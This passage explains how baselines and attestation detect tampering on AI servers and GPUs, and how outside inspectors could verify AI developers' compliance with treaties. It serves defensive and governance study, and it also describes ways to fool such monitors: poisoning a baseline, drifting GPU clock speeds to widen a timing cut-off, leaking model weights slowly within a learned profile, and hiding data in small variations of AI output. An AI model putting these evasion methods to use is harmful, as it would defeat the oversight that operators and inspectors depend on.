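These formulas assume that each boot is a separate trial with the same chance of a new value. Restarting one server 300 times in an afternoon gives enough boots, but it can't reveal a change that arrives with next month's Secure Boot list. Lacko and Švenda's 1,000 boots of each systemd version put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the chance of unexpected variation per boot, but only for a virtual machine.

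A fleet-wide update breaks the assumption because one event changes many machines at once. Suppose the BIOS entry has a 1% chance of changing at each boot, and the operator installs a new BIOS on 1,000 servers overnight. The formula predicts about 10 changes and gives 1,000 changes a probability of practically zero, so a detector that relied on it would report an attack on the entire fleet.

Thousands of boots with unchanged measurements between updates are not evidence about what the next update will change, because each update is only one trial. If PCR 7 has stayed the same through three updates, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the probability that the next one changes it is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

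### Comparing identical machines

An operator can also compare servers with one another. If 999 servers of one model and release report the same hash for a driver and one server reports a different hash, that server is the one to inspect. This comparison needs no reference value or boot history, so it works on the day a new batch arrives. It can also catch a rollback after an update has reached every server, because a server that returns to the old release stands out even if the old hash is still on the approved list.

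During the rollout, however, the first server to receive the update differs from the others, and the operator needs deployment records to tell it from a compromised one. NICo's profiles partly avoid this problem by separating servers by BIOS version, but an operator who compares servers within those groups should also watch for very small groups. A malicious BIOS that reported an unusual version could put its server in a group of one, with no other servers to compare it with.

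*Blacksheep* (Bianchi, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2012) applied fleet comparison to the memory of running Windows machines. The tool copied each machine's memory and compared every pair of copies by their loaded modules, kernel code, kernel data, and the addresses through which programs and devices enter the kernel. It ignored code differences caused only by the load address. Exact data values varied too much between healthy machines, so it recorded only whether each position held zero, a memory address of a particular kind, or some other value.

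Counting differences in the memory itself gives a measure of distance, which comparing hashes of the same memory could not. The tool divided each count by the largest count for any pair in the fleet, then added the four results. Here is an example with invented counts.

| Comparison | Largest count in the fleet | Two clean machines | One clean, one infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | 2 | 0 | 1 |
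| Code | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Data | 1,500 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Entry addresses | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total distance | | 0.2 | 0.5 + 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 3.3 |

The tool then grouped machines that were close together and marked small groups as suspect. It found the kernel changes made by every rootkit the team tried. The team set the grouping threshold by hand after small experiments. The scaling is a weakness in a completely clean fleet, where one harmless code difference could be the largest and would then count as much as the rootkit's 40 do in the table.

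The method assumes that most machines are clean. Bianchi and colleagues thought this was reasonable when an intruder starts with a few machines, but accepted that the tool would fail if a worm spread a rootkit through the fleet. Nadim and colleagues say the same weakness affects this whole family of methods, including Fluorescence, which uses deep learning and clustering to find outliers among similar virtual machines.

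The assumption that most machines are clean is fragile in small fleets. An operator with two servers that differ can't tell from the comparison which is at fault. With four servers, an intruder who controls three makes the clean one look suspicious. The owner of a single DGX B200 could still compare its eight GPUs with one another. This would expose tampering with one GPU's stored firmware but not a malicious driver, because the same driver serves all eight.

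### Invariants that a tool learns from snapshots

An expert could write down the invariants in the previous section. Baliga, Ganapathy and Iftode (2008), in *Automatic Inference and Enforcement of Kernel Data Structure Invariants*, built Gibraltar to find such invariants automatically.

1. A separate computer read the kernel's memory through a network card in the monitored machine.
2. Gibraltar rebuilt the kernel's data structures from that memory, using definitions from the kernel's source code.
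3. It took 15 snapshots while a clean machine ran a standard set of performance tests.
4. It kept every property that held in all 15 snapshots, such as a constant value, a fixed list length, or one list always being part of another.
5. It checked later snapshots against those properties and raised an alert at any violation.

Gibraltar inferred the rule that every process in the run queue must also be in the process list, which researchers had previously written by hand. It also inferred properties that few people would think to write down. On the test machine, the three free-memory thresholds that control when the kernel reclaims memory were always 255, 510 and 765 pages. One attack raised all three above 200,000, so the kernel constantly moved data to disk even though plenty of memory was free. The attack changed no code or function pointers, so the usual hashes would have missed it.

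Gibraltar detected all 20 rootkits tested, with a false-positive rate of 0.65%. But of about 718,000 invariants, only about 40,600 (6%) stayed valid across reboots. Many of the others referred to a structure by its position in a linked list, which differed at the next boot. Gibraltar therefore had to rebuild most of its baseline after every restart. The lasting invariants gave some protection in the meantime, but only until somebody reconfigured or recompiled the kernel.

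Fifteen snapshots is also a small sample. By the formula above, a property that held in all of them could still fail in up to 18% of snapshots, even if the fifteen were independent. Snapshots from one session of one set of tests probably aren't independent. The experiment used a Linux 2.4 kernel on a machine with 1 gigabyte of memory, so its false-positive rate is weak evidence of the rate on an AI server under a changing load.

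### Timing a checksum on a GPU

A baseline can include direct measurements of time. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) uses timing to check an NVIDIA A100 GPU without relying on any secret key in the chip. Its verifier runs on the same server, inside an Intel SGX enclave.

1. The verifier loads a checksum program onto the GPU and sends it random numbers.
2. The program reads its own code in an unpredictable order that depends on those numbers, and combines what it reads into a checksum.
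3. The verifier works out the correct checksum for itself and measures how long the GPU took to answer.
4. If both the checksum and the time are acceptable, the verifier and the GPU agree on an encryption key. The checked program then hashes the customer's GPU program, so that the verifier can compare the result with the expected hash before the program runs.

An attacker who has modified the checksum program can still produce the right answer by keeping a clean copy of the code and redirecting reads to it, but this takes extra instructions. The original program therefore uses nearly all of the GPU's computing capacity, leaving little idle time in which to hide the extra work.

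| Measurement on the A100 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Average for the unmodified program | 0.4941 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0009 |
| Cut-off (average plus 2.5 standard deviations) | 0.4964 |
| Minimum with one extra instruction in the loop | 0.4966 |

Ivanov and colleagues estimate that about 0.5% of clean runs exceed the cut-off, in which case the verifier repeats the check. On a server with eight GPUs, at least one false alarm would occur in about 4% of rounds (1 − 0.995^8). The team concluded that nobody could insert an instruction undetected, but the evidence is 100 runs and a gap of 0.0002 seconds. None of the 100 tampered runs finished within the cut-off, though by the 3/n bound, up to 3% of such runs could still do so. Repeating the challenge would reduce that risk.

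A larger problem is that these figures come from a version without one of the planned defences. An attacker could run a modified program from one part of memory while calculating the checksum over an untouched copy elsewhere. To prevent this, the full design uses code that rewrites itself according to the running checksum. The rewriting made the GPU wait for new instructions and reduced it to 75% of its peak speed, leaving unused capacity that an attacker could exploit. The paper gives no cut-off for that version. A further variant restored full speed, but the verifier then needed between 8 and 39 minutes to calculate the expected answer, depending on the processor.

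Legitimate changes can also make a GPU fail the timing check. The cut-off is less than 0.5% above the average time, so a GPU whose clock ran 0.5% slow would fail. SAGE assumes the verifier knows the exact GPU model and clock speed, and a different model would need its own checksum program and baseline.

The H100, the generation after the A100, can sign reports of its own measurements, so a verifier no longer has to infer the state of its firmware from timing. SAGE's timing check still has one advantage, since a key stolen from a chip doesn't help an attacker pass the check. Both approaches establish what was on the GPU at one moment, so programs that run afterwards need a different kind of baseline.

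### Profiles of GPU programs

GPUs contain performance counters, which record how many instructions a program runs and how often it reads or writes memory. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) records these counts during a trusted run and compares later runs with the recording. Whole runs can't be compared because scheduling and other programs stretch or shift the pattern, so ShadowScope divides a job into segments, typically one for each GPU program it launches.

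A marker function runs before and after each segment. It performs a type of memory operation that ordinary programs rarely use, so it shows up clearly in the counters. The markers can also encode the input size, so the verifier can choose the recording made for that size. The verifier then slides one trace along the other to find the best fit and accepts the segment if the correlation is above 0.8. Four failed segments in a row raise an alarm.

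The team tested this on two NVIDIA GPUs, a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060, with 100 reference traces, 100 normal traces and 100 attack traces for each test program.

| Attack | Average detection | Average false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow that diverts a program to the attacker's code | 96% | 9% |
| Skipped layers in a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Rapid memory access meant to flip neighbouring bits (Rowhammer) | 100% | 4% |
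| Memory access meant to slow other programs | 100% | 4% |

Some results were much worse than the averages. For one sorting program, detection fell to 87% and false alarms rose to 25%, because the program finished so quickly that the counters produced fewer than 20 readings. Running another program at the same time also made normal traces less similar to the reference, which Almusaddar and colleagues expect to cause more false alarms.

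Requiring four failures in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if segments failed independently, because a second program that disturbs one segment will probably disturb the next three as well. If each healthy segment had an independent 10% chance of failing, four in a row would happen with probability 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. The rule also tolerates tampering that spoils three consecutive segments.

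ShadowScope assumes that nobody can tamper with the counters. Operators often disable software access to them because one program can use them to spy on another. The paper therefore also proposes a hardware version that would compare the counts inside the GPU, and estimates that it would slow programs by 4.6% on average.

### Learned system-call profiles

Similar counting works on the main processor. NumChecker, one of the systems in Nadim and colleagues' survey, counts hardware events while a virtual machine carries out a system call. If a rootkit has diverted the call through its own code, the count changes. These counts don't change when a rootkit alters only the kernel's data, because the system calls still run their usual instructions.

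The MITRE draft applies the idea to applications. Spina and colleagues propose recording how often each process makes each type of system call and comparing these frequencies with a learned profile. They also check each new process against a list of expected ones, and each outbound connection against a list of permitted destinations.

Rare events are the most informative part of such a profile. A program that serves a model may make thousands of read calls a minute, varying by several hundred, but never start another program. If an operator sees no such start in 10,000 minutes (about a week), the chance of one is at most 0.03% a minute by the 3/n bound. Harmless starts could still happen as often as every two or three days, and a maintenance script that runs only at the end of the month could cause one.

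The draft therefore has a learning mode. Its runtime checks can return PASS, ALERT or FAIL, and in learning mode an unusual event produces an ALERT. The verifier logs it and notifies the operator, but the virtual machine keeps its access. Checks on the platform and the software images can only pass or fail, because they compare evidence with approved values.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose an attacker has tampered with 1 boot in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of tampered boots and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of clean ones. In a million boots, it would catch 99 of the 100 tampered ones and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

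| | Boots | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 100 | 99 |
| Clean | 999,900 | about 5,000 |

99 ÷ (99 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

A fleet of 1,000 servers that each boot once a day would have five false alarms a day and a real one about every ten days, so only about 2% of the alarms would be real. By the time a real one occurred, the staff would have investigated about 50 healthy servers and might have stopped looking closely.

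The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the true rate of tampering, which nobody knows. If 1 boot in 1,000 were tampered with, about 17% of alarms would be real. Improving detection from 99% to 100% would barely change the share in either example, but lowering the false-alarm rate would raise it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, half the alarms in the original example would be real. Demonstrating a rate that low takes about 30,000 clean boots with no false alarms.

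Adding a second check is usually easier. If the operator acts only when two independent, equally good detectors both raise an alarm, false alarms fall to 0.5% × 0.5%, or 25 in a million boots, while 98 of the 100 tampered boots still trigger both. About 80% of the alarms are then real. This works only if the detectors fail for different reasons. Repeating a timing test reduces random noise, but repeating a hash comparison after an unannounced update gives the same mismatch each time.

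### How a baseline goes wrong

If machines are already compromised during the learning period, the tampering becomes part of the baseline, as with trust on first use. It can also prevent a valid rule from being learned. Suppose a rootkit was hiding a process during all 15 of Gibraltar's snapshots. The rule that every running process must be in the process list would have failed, so Gibraltar would never have adopted it and would then miss any other hidden process too. Learning from freshly installed machines that came in different deliveries reduces the risk, as does checking the baseline against vendor values where those exist.

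Operators often update a baseline automatically to keep up with normal change. If the cut-off followed recent averages, an attacker could exploit this, as SAGE's figures illustrate. The attacker lowers the GPU's clock speed slightly each week, so the checksum takes 0.001 seconds longer each time, well within the 0.0023-second margin. After four weeks, the average is 0.4981 seconds and the cut-off is about 0.5004. The attacker then restores the clock speed and inserts an extra instruction. The run takes about 0.4977 seconds, which passes. Comparing every later baseline with the original would reveal the drift.

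Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who stays within the learned profile will not trigger an alert. For example, if a server's outgoing traffic normally varies by several gigabytes a day, an intruder could send out a 100-gigabyte weight file over 100 days at 1 gigabyte a day. The draft also mentions hiding data in DNS lookups, which most servers have to make.

### When a statistical result may block a server

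The arithmetic above supports treating statistical results only as alerts. If 98% of alarms are false, automatic blocking mostly removes healthy servers, and an unannounced update could remove all of them at once. ShadowScope's design stops a GPU program as soon as it fails validation. At the 9% false-alarm rate in the overflow test, that would stop about one healthy run in eleven.

The argument for blocking is that an intruder can copy a model's weights in seconds, while a person may take hours to read an alert. In the MITRE draft, a learned profile can therefore block once the operator has ended learning mode, and a FAIL from that profile withdraws trust from the virtual machine.

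Which argument is stronger depends on what a mistake costs. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, L the loss that blocking would prevent, and C the cost of blocking a healthy server. Blocking is worthwhile on average when

q × L > (1 − q) × C

With q at 2%, L has to be at least about 50 times C. This condition is easy to meet before a server receives a job, because holding the server back for an hour while a second check runs uses up one server-hour, and a stolen model is worth far more than 50 server-hours. It is much harder to meet in the middle of a training run on 500 servers, where stopping one may stop them all. In that case, unless a second independent check also fails, an operator could let the job continue, alert the staff, and inspect the server at the next checkpoint.

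Automatic blocking also needs a limit. If 5 servers in 1,000 fail within an hour, blocking all 5 is reasonable. If 300 fail, the most likely cause is a change that reached them all, and the operator should stop any rollout and find the cause before blocking more. The limit shouldn't release servers that are already blocked, because an attacker could then free a compromised server by causing harmless failures on hundreds of others.

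A good statistical result should never override a failed exact check. If a server's BIOS hash is missing from the approved list, finding the same hash on 400 other servers doesn't show that the server is safe, since all 401 may have come from the same compromised supplier.

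## When the operator of the machines is the party being checked

In most of the examples so far, the verifier owned the servers or worked for the company that did. It could look up whether a technician had replaced a network card or an update was under way, and it had little reason to doubt the answer. An outside verifier can't look up these changes and trust the answer in the same way.

A customer who rents accelerators wants evidence that the cloud provider can't read its model or alter its results, but the provider chooses the firmware, installs the updates and repairs the parts. An inspector who checks an AI developer's compliance with a law or treaty has a harder task because the developer also writes the servers' software, may gain from breaking the rules, and has code and model weights to keep secret. Under a treaty between rival states, the developer's government might help it cheat,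 and the inspector may distrust the companies that designed and made the chips.

Suppose a server's BIOS measurement changes and one of its GPUs reports a new identifier. The operator explains that it installed BIOS release 1.8.0 and replaced a faulty GPU. An outsider can check the BIOS measurement against the vendor's manifest, if there is one, but only the operator's records show that the old GPU failed. Requiring the operator to announce each change in advance would stop it from inventing a reason after a mismatch, but a dishonest operator could still announce a false repair.

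Several methods from earlier sections also become weaker. With trust on first use, the operator would choose the machine that sets the reference. Comparing identical servers wouldn't expose an operator that had modified all of them. An operator could also corrupt a baseline by making a register's value vary for months before tampering with the code measured into that register.

### Who supplies the reference values

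A customer who builds a virtual machine image can calculate its reference hash, but must rely on someone else for the reference values of the firmware and the provider's own software. Spina and colleagues describe what each party sees when the customer's software runs in a trusted execution environment. The provider sees the evidence about hardware and firmware, but not the customer's software. The tenant who rents the virtual machine gets the full hardware report and the image hash. The end user of a service on that machine gets a report tied to the connection and perhaps a summary of the other checks.

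Unless the report is tied to the connection, a customer could receive a valid report from one machine while sending its data to another. The MITRE draft therefore requires the report to contain a commitment to the key that secures the customer's connection.

An inspector can't rely on the developer for the expected hashes, and under a treaty may not accept the chip designer's either. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that the two sides create the reference values together by emulating a compliant boot inside a trusted execution environment. This would produce the measurements without showing the inspector the developer's code. But the inspector would need some other reason to trust the environment, and the two sides would have to repeat the process for every approved release.

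Secure boot raises a similar question, because the hardware vendor normally decides which firmware a chip accepts. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to revoke the vendor's key and give that authority to the inspector. The inspector would then also control how quickly the developer could install a security fix.

### Three types of trust anchor

A trust anchor is whatever the customer ultimately relies on when it accepts a piece of evidence. Spina and colleagues distinguish three types.

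| Type | Path from the chip to the customer | Whom the customer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon-rooted | Certificates lead directly to the chip vendor's public root certificate | The chip vendor, as issuer of the certificates |
| Provider-mediated | The cloud provider adds its own credential, or checks the report and signs the result | The chip vendor and the cloud provider |
| Vendor-service-mediated | The chip vendor runs an online service that signs the result | The chip vendor, as manufacturer and as operator of the service |

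One server can use several types, such as a silicon-rooted report for the processor and a vendor service for the GPUs. The draft requires operators to disclose the type for each piece of evidence. Intel Trust Authority, which checks quotes for Manifold, appears to be a vendor service.

Spina and colleagues don't rank the types, since a customer who already trusts its cloud provider may lose little by accepting the provider's result. But that result adds little for a customer whose main worry is the provider. The draft expects end users who didn't choose the provider to accept only silicon-rooted evidence. Those users would need to run their own verifier or find an independent one, and keep its reference values current through every update, because a silicon-rooted certificate shows that a genuine chip signed the hash but not whether the hash belongs to good firmware.

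The types also stop being distinct when the provider makes its own chips, because the provider then owns the silicon vendor's root certificate. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), it is increasingly common for providers to make their own chips, and collusion is less likely when the vendor and operator are separate.

### Public logs of released software

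A customer learns very little from a hash if nobody outside the provider knows what it refers to. A government could compel a provider to install a malicious build, and the server would correctly report that build's hash. The Trusted Computing Group recommends linking hashes to something customers can check, either an audit that all customers share or a public copy of the software, with a log that prevents the provider from rewriting its history.

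The toy hash from the earlier sections, new P = (3 × P + m) mod 100, shows how such a log works. Suppose the provider publishes the hashes of three releases, 45, 50 and 66, and signs a running summary after each one.

After release 1: (3 × 0 + 45) mod 100 = 45
After release 2: (3 × 45 + 50) mod 100 = 85
After release 3: (3 × 85 + 66) mod 100 = 21

If the provider later deletes release 3, the summary goes back to 85, and any customer who kept the signed 21 can show that an entry was removed. Customers also have to compare summaries with one another, because the provider could show different customers different logs. Real logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree, so a customer can check one release without downloading the whole log.

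The customer's policy can then accept any release that appears in the log and has passed an audit, without a new rule for each update. The provider can still install a malicious build, but customers will reject it unless the provider publishes its hash in the log, which leaves permanent evidence. Someone still has to audit the software, and if the provider releases a new version every week and an audit takes two weeks, customers must accept unaudited software or make the provider wait.

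An operator can publish a hash of its code while keeping the code secret. An auditor can examine the code in confidence and sign a statement about the hash, much like the property certificates described earlier. But a hash hides only data that outsiders can't guess. If a setting is either "on" or "off", anyone can hash both words and see which result matches. Hashing the setting together with a secret random number prevents this, but the operator must give the auditor that number so the auditor can check the hash.

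### Physical possession

Attestation evidence depends on secrets and protected circuits inside chips, and the operator being checked has those chips in its own building. It has time, equipment and privacy that a remote attacker lacks. Signed hardware evidence is therefore weaker against the operator than against an outsider, even if every signature is valid.

An inspector can compensate by visiting. Baker and colleagues recommend inspecting a random sample of machines for tampering unless the hardware can resist it altogether. Their proposals concern projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which helps with the sampling. Suppose a developer has 10,000 servers with eight GPUs each and hides a project on 4,000 GPUs. It must tamper with 500 servers, or 5% of the total. A random sample of 60 servers would include at least one of them with a probability of

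1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

If the developer tampered with only ten servers, the same sample would miss all of them about 94% of the time. The calculation also assumes that tampering leaves marks an inspector can recognise, and that the inspector chooses the servers. Developers will worry about what inspectors might see, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer's staff accompany the inspectors, as in nuclear arms control.

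### Signed workload certificates

Boot measurements show which firmware and software a server started, but not whether the models the developer trains on it comply with limits a treaty might set. Baker and colleagues propose that the chips also sign certificates describing the workloads they run.

1. The developer declares whether a job trains or runs a model, and where in memory the weights and data are.
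2. Approved system software, which secure boot has checked, compares this declaration with the code and data in use.
3. The chip signs a certificate linking the result, such as a trained model, to the code and data that produced it.
4. The inspector checks the certificates, if necessary inside a trusted execution environment that keeps the details secret.

Secure boot must be at least tamper-evident, meaning the developer can't disable it without leaving a trace. Otherwise the developer could turn it off, run a forbidden job, restart with the approved software and produce a clean quote. One remedy is a counter in the chip that goes up whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware and can never go down. The developer could then switch freely between approved releases, and the inspector would only have to check that the counter hadn't changed.

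The inspector also needs to know that the developer hasn't withheld any certificates. Each chip could count the certificates it signs, or the inspector could add up the computing time they cover. In a 30-day month, 1,000 GPUs provide 720,000 GPU-hours. If the certificates cover 650,000, the missing 70,000 could come from a hidden job on about 97 GPUs or from ordinary repairs, updates and idle time.

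The main advantage of this approach is that the chip has direct access to the code and data, whereas outside devices have to infer them. The main difficulty is trusting the chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are robust, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Some flaws can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Checking a declaration when the developer deliberately disguises its weights or data is also still an unsolved problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise concludes that attesting workloads on AI accelerators needs more research before regulators could rely on it.

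### The SL5 standard

A developer may also need attestation to protect itself from a foreign state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI company could protect its most valuable models against an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 expert staff. The preliminary draft sets stricter requirements for accelerators than most commercial products meet, though it isn't designed for inspectors.

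Accelerators that handle protected models must measure their own boot, sign the measurements with a key that the host computer can't reach, and authenticate one another before exchanging data. They must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and the individual programs that run on them must also be signed. The company must verify attestation continuously and keep a tamper-evident log.

These rules reduce the number of legitimate configurations, because nobody can change the code around a protected model without first testing and signing the new code. They also slow work down, since researchers can't write and run code interactively in the same environment and have to do their experiments elsewhere on the network.

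Current hardware doesn't meet the draft's requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory protection and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, including the example server's B200, depend on a trusted execution environment on the main processor. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so the draft urges companies to approach chip vendors early if they want this level of security by 2028 or 2029. The arrangement also wouldn't satisfy an inspector who distrusts the manufacturer, because the manufacturer approves the firmware.

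### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a separate device that both sides can examine. This "guarantee processor" would monitor an accelerator and check its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, so it doesn't have to rely on what the accelerator reports about itself.

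The rules could change only if enough of the agreed parties approved. Suppose five governments vote on each update and at least three must approve it. No single government could weaken the rules or block an urgent security fix, although any three together could do either. If the treaty required all five votes instead, one government could block a fix and leave a known flaw in every device.

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways of building the device. A guarantee processor inside the accelerator itself would be hardest to remove, but they estimate it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to reach most of the hardware used for frontier AI. This includes one to four years to change the chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to lose their importance. If manufacturers had begun in October 2026, it would reach that point between mid-2030 and autumn 2034. The proposal's target for large-scale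 deployment is 2027.

Adding the device to existing servers would be faster, for example by replacing the network card, but a separate part is easier to disconnect and needs a strong enclosure. Changing the accelerator's firmware would be faster still, but it depends on the security features already in the chip. The report suggests, as a rough guide, that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support.

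### Which chips belong to the same cluster

These proposals also need to establish which chips took part in a job. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Reuel and colleagues, listed this as unsolved and raised the question of how attestation could work for groups of different devices and for disaggregated machines, whose parts each have their own processor and firmware.

The system Google described in May 2024 solves much of this for a company checking its own machines, because Google's records show which parts belong to each machine. Later work has made progress within a single server. The MITRE draft requires a separate report from every GPU, lists the total number, and derives the random numbers for the GPU and processor reports from the same inputs. Manifold puts the GPU evidence inside the processor's quote.

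*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, is more pessimistic, stating that GPU confidential computing doesn't yet support jobs that use several GPUs. That looks out of date for a single server, since Intel's workflow and the MITRE draft both cover machines with several GPUs. But checking eight GPUs in one server is much easier than showing an outsider which of thousands of GPUs trained a model.

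Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip connect only to other chips that have a valid certificate, or that the cluster's main processor record every chip's identity. Replacing a GPU would then change the list of member chips, so the inspector would again need an explanation from the operator. Neither method would reveal a second cluster that the developer never declared.

### Recording all traffic at the cluster's edge

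The proposals above depend on hardware inside or beside each server. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes leaving the servers alone and recording everything that enters or leaves the data centre.

1. A gateway device sits on every link between the cluster and the outside world.
2. The gateway rewrites technical fields in each packet that could carry hidden messages, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry any either.
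3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The developer keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspector selects some hashes, and the developer must send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility repeats the calculations and checks the results without showing the data to the inspector.

Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, so the developer can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector. Both sides contribute to the random values the gateway needs. For example, if the developer commits to 7 and the inspector to 6 before either reveals its number, they can use the last digit of the sum, 3, which neither could have chosen alone.

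The main advantage is that firmware updates, replaced parts and changes in boot order don't affect the check, because nobody compares the servers' measurements. But some changes matter in step 4, because repeating an AI calculation exactly generally requires the same hardware, software and grouping of requests. The developer would therefore have to record these details for every job, including each software update.

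If the facility can't reproduce an output exactly, the developer can hide information in small variations in the text. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) could escape this way. In their worst case, 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second.

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leave the data centre in about 2.3 days. Better methods for repeating calculations exactly would reduce the leak. The gateway also can't detect a forbidden calculation whose useful result is only a few bits long. The design assumes that physical monitoring rules out any other connection.

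Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, and its materials to be cheap. They consider storage costs negligible for a large data centre, although their worst case of about 200 bytes per token implies nearly 7 petabytes a day before compression. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, about 2,600 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit link. They cite hardware that other researchers have built for such links, but nobody has tested the whole design.

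| Proposal | What happens when a server's configuration changes | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates | Somebody must approve the new system software | Relies on the security of the developer's own chips | Limited open-source version; needs more research |
| SL5 controls | The manufacturer signs firmware and the company signs other code | Current accelerators lack some required features | Preliminary draft, aimed at 2028 or 2029 |
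| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Agreed parties approve changes to the rules | Needs new devices and strong enclosures | Years away if built into chips |
| Traffic recording | The developer records the details needed to repeat each job | Information can leak through AI outputs | Design and software simulation |

None of these could support a treaty today. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with relatively little preparation, though their effectiveness would depend on how many people took part in the deception and how loyal they were.

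### When the inspector finds a mismatch

A company that checks its own servers can take a suspicious one out of service. If an inspector does the same, a harmless firmware bug can cause a diplomatic dispute or stop a large cluster. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong attestation result could condemn hardware worth millions of dollars.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector escalate in steps, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. For a BIOS mismatch after a declared update, the inspector could ask for the firmware image and compare its hash with the vendor's. If the operator claimed to have replaced a part, the inspector could ask to see the old one. Keeping replaced parts until an inspector had examined a sample would be inconvenient, but it would provide evidence of a repair that doesn't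 depend on the operator's records.
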